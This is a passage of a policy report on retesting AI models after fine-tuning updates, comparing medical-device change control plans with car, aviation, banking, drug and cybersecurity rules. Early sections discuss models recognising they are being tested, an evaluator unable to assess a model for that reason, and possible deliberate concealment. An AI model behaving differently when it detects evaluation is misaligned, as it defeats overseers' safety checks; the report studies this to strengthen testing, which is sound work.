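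Rare failures are just as hard to compare. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a failure rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version. Random prompts are impractical for finding one-in-a-million failures, so testers have to look for them deliberately. Attackers also choose their prompts deliberately, so a low average failure rate is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker could achieve. This is the main reason to keep expert testing for severe risks.

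### Differences that come from the test

Even a large, well-designed comparison can mislead if something other than the model's behaviour has changed. Leaked tests are a particular risk for Update C, because its refreshed training data may include published evaluation questions and discussions of the right answers. The new version might then refuse the dangerous requests in those tests but still answer similar ones, which would make it look safer than it is. Leaked questions about viruses could instead make it look more knowledgeable, and so more dangerous, than it is. In either case, a large gap between results on a published set and a newly written set of similar difficulty would be a warning sign.

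A change in the judge can also be mistaken for a change in the model. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in AI models that mark essays. All five changed how severely the judge marked, and none met the study's standard for equivalent scoring. A developer should therefore score the old and new answers with the same judge. It should also keep every old answer so that it can rescore them with a replacement if the provider withdraws the judge, as happened to one judge during the study.

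The judge doesn't have to be perfect if it is the same for both versions. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases largely cancel in the comparison, which matters when the model under test is more capable than its judge. The biases don't cancel if the update changes the model in a way the judge can't recognise.

Testers should also run both versions with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, Kaplan could show that the model trained on 75% harmful answers was within 3 points of its comparison copy. It would therefore have passed a 5-point margin, even though it declined much more with reasoning off. (Kaplan calculated these limits after the experiments, so they show how precise the test was and are not a margin fixed in advance.) Testers also have to decide what to do when a model runs out of its allowance before answering. The copy trained on correct advice ran out at least once on 30% of questions,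 while the unmodified model almost never did. In the main experiments, Kaplan discarded unfinished replies and asked again, which seems to have hidden part of the change.

A new version that recognises tests more often could score better without being safer. Kaplan counted how often models' reasoning mentioned being tested. The usual rate was 11% to 15%, but it reached 34% after training on risky financial advice. This recognition didn't seem to explain Kaplan's results, since results on the questions that looked most like tests changed at least as much as results on the others. Deliberate concealment would be harder to rule out. Kaplan also cites an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A developer can at least compare how often each version mentions being tested, and include prompts from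 real use in the tests.

### Comparing the versions' internal activity

A developer with access to the weights can also compare the two versions internally. Kaplan's internal measure covered seven traits in one middle layer of each model, using 115 prompts. It changed even when Qwen's answers with reasoning on did not, so an internal comparison could catch a problem that a behavioural test with reasoning on would miss.

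But these readings are imprecise. On some traits, two training runs on the same data differed by up to about 20% of the shift that fully harmful training caused, while changing the test prompts moved the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars that reflect only the choice of prompts make the readings look much more certain than they are. Harmless training also moves the readings, so a developer would need to compare update B with a similar fine-tune on unrelated, accurate material. For now, a large internal change is a better reason to move an update up a tier than to reject it. Kaplan's two models had only eight and nine billion weights, and it is unclear how well the method works on much larger ones.

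### Updates that come with a guarantee

Some researchers want to prove in advance that an update will preserve a property, so that nobody has to retest it. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues calculate a range for each weight, and the model keeps the property as long as every weight stays within its range. If an update moves a weight outside its range, the method moves it back to the nearest edge.

Suppose a tiny model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. The weights are 0.6 and 0.5, both inputs are 1, and the output of 1.1 must not fall below 0.8. If each weight can move by up to 0.15, the lowest possible output is 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.8, so any update within those ranges is safe. If an update changed the weights to 0.7 and 0.2, the method would raise the 0.2 to 0.35, the bottom of its range. It would do this even though the original update gave an acceptable output of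 0.9, because the ranges are cautious and exclude some safe updates.

This caution grows with each layer because the method assumes the worst case at every step, so the early layers of a deep network can become almost impossible to change. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, on the last layer of the image model ResNet18, and on single layers added to the fixed output of larger language models. They didn't certify updates to a whole language model, and they preserved only accuracy on an earlier task, so the method is still far from guaranteeing that a chatbot will keep refusing dangerous requests.

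Usama and Qadir offer a weaker, statistical guarantee that works on much larger models. Like self-distillation, their method penalises the new version during training for departing from the old version's answers, here on ordinary prompts. For the medical update to the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, a strong penalty cut the share of changed answers outside medicine from 9.9% to 1.4%, but it also removed part of the small medical improvement. They could then certify, usually with a few hundred to a few thousand prompts, that the update had changed fewer than 5% of answers outside medicine. In a final check on new questions, 12 of 13 updates passed, on models of up to 72 billion weights. None passed in open-ended chat, because the noise from batching alone exceeded the limit.

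A limit of 5% on all answers is too loose for refusals. Dangerous requests may make up much less than 5% of a chatbot's traffic, so an update could reverse every refusal and still pass. Usama and Qadir found a similar problem when they inserted 400 false facts into the same Qwen model. With the penalty, the update changed only 5.3% of all answers outside its scope, but about 90% of those about subjects closely related to the edited ones. They recommend certifying important groups of questions separately, which for update B would mean at least refusals and questions about other people. The limits also add up over successive updates, so after about 20 updates at 5% each, the combined limit reaches 100% and no longer rules out any change.

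## Getting changes approved in advance: the medical device model

A developer that chooses its own tests and margins can make both too lenient. Manufacturers of AI medical devices in the United States can instead agree on them with the regulator in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the tests each change must pass and the results that count as passing. If the regulator authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes later without a new application.

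### Why device makers left their software alone

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices by three main routes. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. Most others need 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. New types of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the scheme is based on evaluating a device at one point in time and expecting it to stay largely the same.

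A manufacturer normally needs a new 510(k) clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a device with premarket approval, a change that affects either one at all generally requires a supplementary application. Retraining can easily trigger these requirements, even when it improves the device. Suppose a program that looks for strokes in brain scans misses 10% of them, and retraining would cut this to 8%. The manufacturer may have to prepare an application and wait for a decision while hospitals keep using the version that misses more strokes. It may well decide not to release the update because the improvement is too small to justify the work.

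Manufacturers therefore generally lock their models after authorisation, as *AEGIS* (2026) describes. A locked model can still get worse as patients and scanners change. The FDA's adverse event database doesn't pick up a gradual decline, because a decline alone isn't a reportable event.

### The statute and the guidance

The FDA proposed change control plans in a 2019 discussion paper, and Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer needs no supplement or new 510(k) for a change that is consistent with an authorised plan. The FDA can set performance requirements, prescribe labelling and require the manufacturer to give notice if the device does not work as intended under the plan. Section 515C covers all devices that need premarket approval or 510(k) clearance, whether or not they use AI.

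FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details for AI. The agency published a draft in April 2023 and the final guidance in December 2024. It reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025 (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025) and kept the same three-part plan. The guidance is not binding, and FDA staff stressed in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional.

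### What goes into a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each intended change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make the changes, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same version. The agency will consider plans for fully automatic updates, but recommends clear limits on what those updates can change.

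The second part, the modification protocol, sets out the method for each change under four headings:

- **Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect new data and establish the right answers. It has to keep test data away from the people and processes that train the model, and the test data should generally come from different sites.
- **Retraining.** It identifies which components can change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or a measured drift.
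- **Performance tests.** It fixes the metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, and also checks functions that the change was not meant to affect.
- **Update procedure.** It describes how the new version will reach users, what they will learn about it and how the manufacturer will monitor it afterwards.

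The comparison with the original device keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed over many updates.

The third part, the impact assessment, covers the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect. The manufacturer must also show how the tests in the protocol would control each risk.

### Changes inside and outside the plan

A planned change should maintain or improve safety or effectiveness, and must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA gives three types of change that may qualify: retraining on new data of the same kind to improve performance, extending the device to new sources of input such as another make of scanner, and adapting it to a subgroup of its existing patients for whom data were previously scarce.

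One of the agency's hypothetical examples is a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The new version must produce significantly fewer, and its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) must stay within a fixed margin of the original device's. The FDA does not specify the figures, but suppose the original detects 90% and the margin is two percentage points. A version that halved the false alarms would still fail if the test could not rule out a fall in sensitivity to 87%.

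In a variation on the example, the retrained model turns out to predict instability before it starts. Although this ability is welcome, the manufacturer would need a new application to add it to the device's stated use, because the plan didn't specify it in advance and contains no method for testing predictions.

A planned change can also lose its protection if the manufacturer doesn't follow its protocol when making it. In another example, a company retrains its ventilator software for the intended group of patients but has to establish the right answers by a method that isn't in its protocol. The company would need a new application. If a manufacturer releases a significant change that departs from its plan without a new application, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction.

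If a new version misses its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer must normally record the failure and keep the change out of the device. The manufacturer can test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a batch of corrupted test images. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) notes that the final guidance added this clarification. It is reasonable, but if a manufacturer found an excuse to retest after every failure, a harmful update could eventually pass by chance.

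### What users learn

The FDA recommends disclosing on the label that a device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so that users know an update could change its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the manufacturer should describe what it changed, the data it used and how well the device now performs. It should not describe planned changes as already made. The device's public summary should also cover the planned changes and the performance each must reach.

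The agency also suggests that the manufacturer explain in its protocol whether users can decline an update and under what conditions it will return to the old version. If the manufacturer can rerun earlier patients' data through the new model, the agency suggests it explain whether it will tell those patients when the result differs in a way that matters. Abraham and Bucknall found that chatbot providers publish much less about their updates.

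### An update to a lung scan program

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change control plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it combines the two models' results. If the lung capacity is missing, the system uses version 1.

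The researchers, who include IMVARIA staff, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 with the disease and 217 with other lung diseases. Specificity is the share of those 217 patients whom the program correctly did not flag.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Change in points (95% interval) | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) | Above 30%; less than 10 points worse |
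| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) | Above 80%; less than 10 points worse |

Version 2 met all the requirements, but the evidence that it is better is weak. The versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the published rates imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time. This does not count against the update, because the plan required evidence only that version 2 was not seriously worse.

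The ten-point margin is wide. If version 2 had found four fewer of the 83 patients than version 1, instead of three more, it would probably still have passed the comparison. But it would have failed the fixed floor, because it would have found only 30 patients (36%), too few in a sample of this size to show that the true figure is above 30%. This is a good reason for a plan to contain both the margin and the floor.

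The test has two weaknesses that also matter for other AI systems. The 300 patients were the same ones IMVARIA had used to get version 1 authorised. None of them were in the training data, but a company that tests every update on the same patients will gradually fit its model to them. The averages also don't show that detection failed to improve among patients with well-preserved lung function, where both versions found only 11.8% of the cases.

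### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have followed IMVARIA. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, found plans for 43 of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7%. The shares probably differ because the studies used different samples or different definitions of a plan.

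*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) summarises Dabek and colleagues' findings on the 43 plans. Of these, 90% included a list of modifications, 83% a modification protocol, 74% a plan for notifying users and 72% an impact assessment. Of the plans that covered notification, 70% used changes to the label or instructions, 33% messages in the software and 30% direct correspondence. Some plans may contain more than the public records show.

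Dabek and colleagues regard the low numbers as a missed opportunity but could not identify what holds manufacturers back. The law firm Ropes & Gray had warned in its summary of the 2024 guidance that a plan takes substantial work at the start and might not make updates any faster. It also thought the FDA's reliance on individual advice could lead to different answers for different companies. Manufacturers also have to predict what they will want to change and how they will test the result, which is probably another obstacle. Adding a plan to a device already on the market requires another application.

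Published results from updates made under these plans are even harder to find. The Fibresolve study shows that the procedure can work for one modest update, but it can't show whether devices with plans improve faster or harm fewer patients than devices without them.

### Europe, Britain and Canada

The EU guidance MDCG 2020-3 has a much narrower function, though it is sometimes treated as the European counterpart. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2020-3* explains that the guidance concerns devices still sold under certificates from before the current Medical Device Regulation. Manufacturers can keep selling these devices until 2027 or 2028 if they make no "significant change" to the design or purpose. After a significant change, the device needs full certification under the newer law before the manufacturer can ship it again.

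OpenRegulatory lists a changed algorithm, a new or modified architecture and a new diagnostic feature as significant software changes. It lists security updates, new languages and corrections of errors that pose no safety risk as non-significant. Retraining isn't on either list, but a manufacturer would have trouble presenting a retrained diagnostic model as a bug fix. The maker of an older device therefore has much the same reason to leave it unchanged as the vendor of an old recruitment tool has under the AI Act.

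According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), manufacturers of devices certified under the current regulation instead handle changes through their own quality systems and the oversight of notified bodies, the organisations that certify devices in the EU. The AI Act's exception for changes planned in advance is closer to the American model, but the Act does not specify how detailed the planning must be.

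The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would write predetermined change control plans into EU device law. Morgan Lewis' *European Commission Issues Proposal to Simplify Medical Devices Regulations* (2025) describes three classes of change: those a manufacturer can make without telling the notified body first, those it must announce but can make without approval, and those that need approval. Where appropriate, the manufacturer and the notified body could also agree on a predetermined change control plan. The measure was still a proposal in March 2026, when Amand-Eeckhout (2026) summarised it for the European Parliament.

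In 2023 the FDA and its British and Canadian counterparts published five joint principles for predetermined change control plans. Citeline's *FDA Publishes 5 PCCP Principles For ML Devices* describes the principles as a basis for harmonising the three countries' rules. Under them, a plan should be limited to specific changes, based on risk and evidence, transparent to users and maintained throughout the device's life. Health Canada's 2025 guidance on machine learning devices lets manufacturers include a plan in a licence application. Britain's regulator has proposed adding plans to its device rules, according to *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024).

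### A draft plan for chatbot corrections

A chatbot developer could write a similar plan for fine-tunes like update B, which corrects the false statement about Anna Berg's conviction. The figures below are illustrative and assume that the last fully evaluated version helped with 1.0% of dangerous requests, as in the earlier worked example.

| Part of the plan | Rule for each batch of corrections |
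|---|---|
| Permitted change | Fine-tuning to stop false statements about named people that someone has reported and staff have checked |
| Permitted data | At most 20 people and 50 examples per person; each answer is a verified fact or the model's own reply that it has no reliable information |
| Frozen components | System prompt, filters, search, tools and reasoning settings; also the training method, step size and number of passes |
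| Correction test | The false statement never appears in 300 varied questions per person in each main language |
| Refusal test | On 10,000 new dangerous requests, the failure rate rises by less than 0.5 points and stays below 1.5%, both with reasoning on and with it off |
| Test on other people | Accuracy about namesakes and unrelated people falls by less than one point, as does the share of harmless questions answered |
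| Stopping rule | One failed test blocks the batch; two failed batches in a row, any severe new failure or six months without a full evaluation suspends the plan |

The developer should run the correction test with any output block on Anna Berg switched off, or the model will pass because of the block. If the false statement never appears in 300 independent answers, its true rate is probably below 1%. Even that rate may be too high for a serious accusation, so the developer could keep the block in place after releasing the fine-tune.

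Each batch has to pass the refusal test against both its predecessor and the last fully evaluated version. If the versions disagree as often as in the earlier worked example, a harmless batch has about a 98% chance of passing with 10,000 independent requests. If every batch instead raised the failure rate by 0.1 points, each would have about an 88% chance of passing against its predecessor alone. Against the last fully evaluated version, the second batch would have about a 66% chance and the fourth about 12%. The plan would probably stop a slow decline within a few batches. The fixed limit of 1.5% serves the same purpose as Fibresolve's floor, because each full evaluation would otherwise set a new and possibly worse baseline.

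An AI judge would have to score most of these answers. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard for validating such judges, and proposes that clinicians independently evaluate any update a judge has selected. The chatbot developer could have experts check the answers where the two versions disagree. At the earlier rate, the versions would disagree on about 160 requests. Checking both versions' answers, about 320 in total, would take about 27 hours at five minutes each.

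### Where a chatbot differs from a device

Fibresolve answers one question, and surgical tissue helped to establish the right answer for 94.7% of the patients in its test. The developer of a general-purpose model has no fixed list of questions to test and often no agreed answers. Experts may disagree, for example, about whether explaining how a virus spreads is educational or dangerous. The draft plan's refusal test can cover only the dangers chosen in advance, while users can ask the model about anything.

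The second difference is that no regulator in the United States or the EU approves a general-purpose model before release. China comes closer, since its authorities review many public chatbots. Elsewhere, the developer would in effect be authorising its own plan, and it could loosen a limit on the day a batch failed. By contrast, a device manufacturer that departs from its approved plan risks having its product seized. For chatbots, the nearest substitute for approval may be to include the plan in a published safety framework, because California can penalise a large developer that does not follow its own framework.

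The FDA has not worked out how to regulate generative AI in devices. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most don't use generative AI, as MedTech Dive reported in August 2026. Experience with change plans therefore comes mostly from programs built for narrow tasks. In the same month, the agency published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is explicitly not guidance. It raises the possibility of testing these devices somewhat as medical schools test doctors, with standard benchmarks followed by checks in realistic clinical use.

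Lawyers commenting on the paper describe problems familiar to chatbot developers. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* notes that a generative AI device can accept open-ended questions and can change through its prompts, search methods or filters as well as its model. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* adds that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying general-purpose model, which another company usually controls. A change control plan can't work without acceptance criteria, and the main criticism in *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) is that the FDA does not discuss how to set them for a device whose answers vary.

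### Why narrow corrections might still fit

These objections are much stronger against a plan that covers every future change to a chatbot than against one that covers only factual corrections. Update B has a single purpose, even though the model does not, and the developer can measure how often the false statement returns. The developer also needs to show only that the new version is not meaningfully worse than one that has already had a full evaluation, so it does not have to define how safe a chatbot ought to be. A device manufacturer uses the original device as its reference in the same way.

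Without a regulator, the plan is less trustworthy but still has some value. A margin set before the first complaint is harder to adjust for convenience than one chosen when a batch is ready and a complainant is waiting. If the developer publishes the plan and the result of every batch, including failures, outsiders can at least see when it changes the rules. An independent evaluator could also hold the test requests so that the developer never trains on them.

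A further advantage is that a developer making corrections in similar batches, with a fixed method and the same tests, would soon have the missing evidence on how such small fine-tunes affect refusals. After twenty batches, it might find that refusals hardly ever change and that it can safely test less, or that some kinds of example do more damage than others and should be excluded.

The plan would still depend on periodic full evaluations to look for rare and catastrophic failures. It also shouldn't cover broad efforts to make the model more truthful, which could badly weaken refusals in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. If a correction like Anna Berg's fails its test, however, the result is tolerable. The developer keeps the old weights and the output filter, which still protects her from the false statement wherever it applies.

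## How other regulated industries control software changes

Car makers, aircraft manufacturers, banks, drug companies and makers of connected devices also have to change software or models after approval. Many of the rules they follow depend on engineers being able to show which parts of a product a change does not affect. A chatbot developer can show this for a change to a filter or a search function, but not for a fine-tune, which can affect every answer. Rules that treat the model as a single unit would therefore suit a fine-tune best.

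### Software numbers for cars

Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car in Europe, an approval authority tests a sample vehicle. A later software update can make thousands of cars differ from that sample. UNECE, the UN body that coordinates vehicle rules, regulates such updates through *UN Regulation No 156* (2021). According to the British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the regulation has applied in the EU to all new vehicle types since July 2024. Since July 2026 it has also applied to new complete vehicles whose manufacturers send out updates that affect approved characteristics.

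The regulation's most distinctive feature is a software identification number for each approval, called an RXSWIN, where X stands for the number of the regulation concerned. UL Solutions' *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* gives the example of steering, which comes under Regulation 79. The steering software has its own number, which changes if an update requires the authority to extend the steering approval or grant a new one. The number for the brakes can stay the same. Under the UN text, the manufacturer must record the exact software versions covered by each number and be able to verify that the software in a car matches the record.

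Before each update, the manufacturer identifies the other systems that depend on the updated one and records whether the update affects anything the authority approved. This includes checking whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle". If the results no longer cover it, the manufacturer has to go back to the authority. The manufacturer can make the first judgement itself only after the authority has audited its procedures and issued a certificate, which lasts at most three years.

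The regulation also requires a car to restore its previous software version or enter a safe state if an update fails during installation. If installing an update on the road could be dangerous, the manufacturer must make sure nobody can drive the car until the installation finishes.

A chatbot developer could give each of its evaluation results a number in the same way. Update B would change every number, so the developer couldn't use the numbers to choose which tests to rerun, but customers could learn from them that they are no longer using the evaluated model. The developer could restore the number for refusals once the new version passed the refusal test.

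GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for amendments to UN Regulations* (2026) describes a plan to extend the scheme by adding provisions on these numbers to thirteen vehicle regulations, including those on brakes and steering, while avoiding duplicate tests where possible.

### Tracing the effects of a change in aircraft software

Most software on airliners follows DO-178C, an industry standard from 2011 that aviation regulators accept as a way of showing compliance. When a manufacturer changes approved software, its engineers carry out a change impact analysis, in which they trace the changed code to the requirements it implements and to the tests for those requirements. They also trace data passed between the changed code and the rest of the program, and check that the program stays within its memory and time limits. They then retest everything the change could have affected.

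Suppose a flight computer runs three routines every 10 milliseconds, and they take 3, 3 and 3.5 milliseconds. If an update lengthens the first to 4 milliseconds, the total rises from 9.5 to 10.5, and the third routine may not finish in time even though its code hasn't changed. The analysis should reveal this. Designers limit such effects through partitioning, which gives each program its own memory and share of processor time so that a change to one can't take resources from another.

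A language model's weights have no such partitions, so the same analysis of a fine-tune would flag every answer for retesting. Some editing methods confine their changes to a separate memory component, but that component is not truly partitioned because the rest of the model uses its output.

### The A320 software update

Careful change control doesn't always prevent a harmful update. On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, suddenly lost altitude. At least ten people were hurt. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* puts the number at 22 in its headline.

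Airbus traced the event to a computer that controls the elevators and ailerons, the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. It found that the computer was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In a statement quoted by AirInsight, Airbus warned that in the worst case the elevators could move without a command and push the aircraft beyond its structural limits. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation regulator, calls the problem "a susceptibility introduced by a software update".

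EASA issued an emergency directive on 28 November 2025. The US regulator also issued one, ordering airlines to replace or modify the software before the affected aircraft flew again (Michigan Public, 2025). The main remedy was to return to an earlier version, L103+. FLYING's *U.S. Airlines Avoid Major Impact From Airbus ELAC Issue* reports that fewer than 100 of about 6,000 potentially affected aircraft soon still needed the fix. In 2026 EASA replaced its emergency directive with one that allows alternative remedies.

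L104 is flight-control software on a certified airliner, so it must have gone through the usual approval process. No explanation of why that process missed the fault appears to be public. The tests may not have reproduced the conditions needed to reveal it. Radiation can flip individual bits in a computer's memory, and the harm this does depends partly on how the software detects and handles corrupted values. If testers flew the old and new versions through the same simulated manoeuvres without corrupting the memory, the two would probably have looked equally safe.

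Good records made the recovery much easier. Airlines could find out which aircraft had L104, and an earlier version was available to replace it.

### Aviation's proposals for AI

Europe has no finished rules for machine learning in aircraft. EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal sets out a general framework for AI that assists people or works with them. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 that would apply the framework to the specific rules for each area of aviation.

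The concept paper behind the proposal seems to cover only models that developers train in advance and freeze at approval, so it gives manufacturers no route to approval for a system that keeps learning in service. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA lists the evidence it expects for an AI system, including robustness tests, configuration control and performance monitoring within a declared operational domain (the conditions the system is designed for). A chatbot developer can control which weights it releases, but would struggle to declare a comparable domain for a product that accepts any question.

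### Independent validation of bank models

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to and how much capital to hold. From 2011, the main US guidance on these models was SR 11-7. It called for validation by people independent of the model's developers, a review of each model at least once a year, and validation of material changes. Three federal agencies rescinded it on 17 April 2026, along with related documents listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

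The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is more flexible. The timing of validation now depends on several factors, including how often and how much a model changes. Departing from the guidance won't in itself lead to supervisory criticism, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing rapidly, so a US bank that uses a chatbot has to decide for itself what controls to apply.

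Britain's equivalent, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, took effect in May 2024. It also calls for a model inventory and independent validation. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative outputs, so it could cover a language model that writes assessments of borrowers.

Independent validation doesn't require a model with separable parts. The Federal Reserve calls it "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and the standing to get them corrected. Such people could test update B as a whole. They would also make up for a weakness in the draft plan for chatbot corrections, which would let the developer loosen its own limits.

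The model inventory would also transfer well. Banks use it to understand risks across all their models, including risks that arise when one model uses another's output. A hospital with such an inventory could have seen that recalibrating its surgical risk score would affect the ward alarms.

Some of the evidence that bank validators use is harder to obtain for a chatbot. If a credit model predicts 20 defaults among 1,000 loans and 32 borrowers default, the bank knows that the model underestimated defaults. A chatbot developer seldom learns whether someone used a dangerous answer to cause harm, so its validators would have to rely much more on tests.

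The guidance also allows for two situations that resemble an urgent correction. When a model no longer performs as expected, a bank can apply an overlay, which adjusts the model's output without changing the model. In the example, the bank could raise every predicted default rate by 60% until it had rebuilt the model. An output block similarly stops a false statement without changing the model. And if a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, it can use the model early, provided that it tells the people concerned about the model's limitations and considers controls such as restricted use or closer monitoring. Early use is reasonable for a credit model, whose errors may become visible in time to limit the losses. It would be riskier for a fine-tune that might have weakened refusals, because a single dangerous answer could do irreversible harm.

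### Frozen models in drug manufacturing

The EU's strictest proposal is Annex 22, a draft addition to its guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. It covers AI in critical tasks, and Scilife gives the example of a camera system that accepts or rejects each tablet. The model must be static, meaning its parameters stay fixed while it is in use, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs always produce identical outputs. According to the draft, as ISPE quotes it, probabilistic models "should not be used in critical GMP applications".

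A manufacturer can retrain its model but must introduce the retrained version as a controlled change. The draft also requires the manufacturer to justify any decision not to retest. This rule would be useful for chatbot developers, who can currently treat a small fine-tune as harmless without giving a reason.

Annex 22 may still change. The EU published the draft for consultation in July 2025, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that respondents supported some use of generative AI. The European Medicines Agency is reconsidering the exclusion and held a workshop on it on 30 June and 1 July 2026, but the workshop did not amend the draft. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), updated on 19 October, still describes the annex as a consultation draft.

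Most commercial chatbots could meet the first requirement, because their weights don't change between releases, but not the second, because their answers to the same prompt vary. The second requirement makes a model easier to test, because each result is repeatable. But it adds less protection than it may seem to, because retraining can change a deterministic model's answers as unpredictably as any other model's.

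Drug companies can also seek regulators' agreement to manufacturing changes in advance. Under ICH Q12, an international guideline adopted in 2019, a company identifies the "established conditions" of its process, the features needed to ensure the drug's quality. It must notify the regulator of changes to these conditions or obtain approval for them, but it can manage other changes itself. It can also submit a protocol that describes a future change, the tests it will run and the results it must achieve. If the regulator approves the protocol and the tests succeed, the company can make the change through a quicker procedure. These protocols resemble the predetermined change control plans for medical devices.

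If a drug company knows from experiments that a tablet's drying temperature affects how fast it dissolves, but that the make of the mixing vessel doesn't matter, it can list the temperature as an established condition and leave out the vessel. A chatbot developer doesn't yet know which features of a small fine-tune affect refusals, so it would have to start with a long list of conditions.

### Urgent patches under the Cyber Resilience Act

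The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices, creates a conflict very similar to the one between correcting a model and evaluating it. The Act requires manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities "without delay" and, where technically feasible, to provide security updates separately from new features (EU, 2024). But a substantial modification, defined much as in the AI Act, makes the product legally new and requires another conformity assessment. If every major patch counted as a substantial modification, manufacturers would have to leave customers exposed while they carried out the assessment.

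The Commission's final guidance, published on 27 July 2026, avoids most of these conflicts by not treating a security update as a substantial modification if it leaves the product's intended purpose unchanged and introduces no new cybersecurity risks. This applies "even where that update may introduce significant technical changes", according to the guidance as quoted by Lewis Silkin. The guidance isn't binding. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but the duties to fix and assess products don't apply until 11 December 2027.

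The draft that the European Commission published earlier in 2026 contains worked examples:

| Update | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a flaw that lets attackers bypass the login | No | Reduces risk and adds no new exposure |
| Adding a "remember me" option to the login | Yes | Attackers could steal the stored login tokens, a risk nobody had assessed |
| Adding group chat to a messaging app | No | The original risk assessment already covered it |
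| Fixing an encryption flaw by moving all files to the manufacturer's servers | Yes | Turns a local tool into a remote service |

The size of a change therefore matters less than its effect. SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the final guidance: neither the version number nor the amount of altered code is decisive. A manufacturer can't avoid an assessment by hiding a new feature in a patch, because a recital in the EU law makes it irrelevant whether the feature and the patch arrive together.

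The final guidance also tightened the exception for security updates. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that a security update can be a substantial modification if it introduces "new or increased" risks that the manufacturer had not foreseen. One example is an update that adds an interface attackers can reach from outside.

The draft describes no quicker procedure for an urgent patch that counts as substantial. The *Blue Guide*'s rule on reusing tests for unaffected parts still applies, but the manufacturer has to demonstrate that those parts are unaffected. The draft treats restricting a function solely to deal with a vulnerability as an ordinary security update, so a manufacturer could switch off a faulty feature at once and take longer over a permanent repair.

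The Act will seldom apply to a false statement about a person. It concerns cybersecurity and doesn't cover websites that people only visit, although it may cover a chatbot app and the remote software the app depends on. But its approach to software changes would suit accuracy corrections fairly well. A correction would need no full reassessment if it kept the system's purpose and added no new or increased risk. Blocking the false claim that Anna Berg was convicted would normally meet both conditions, much as switching off a feature would.

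The developer of update B would need more evidence than the maker of an ordinary patch would. A programmer who corrects a login check can read the changed lines and work out what they do, but nobody can do this with changed weights. Exempting update B from a full reassessment would therefore be reasonable only after it had passed a refusal test.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What it freezes | Who decides whether a change needs approval or reassessment | Evidence that may be reused |
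|---|---|---|---|
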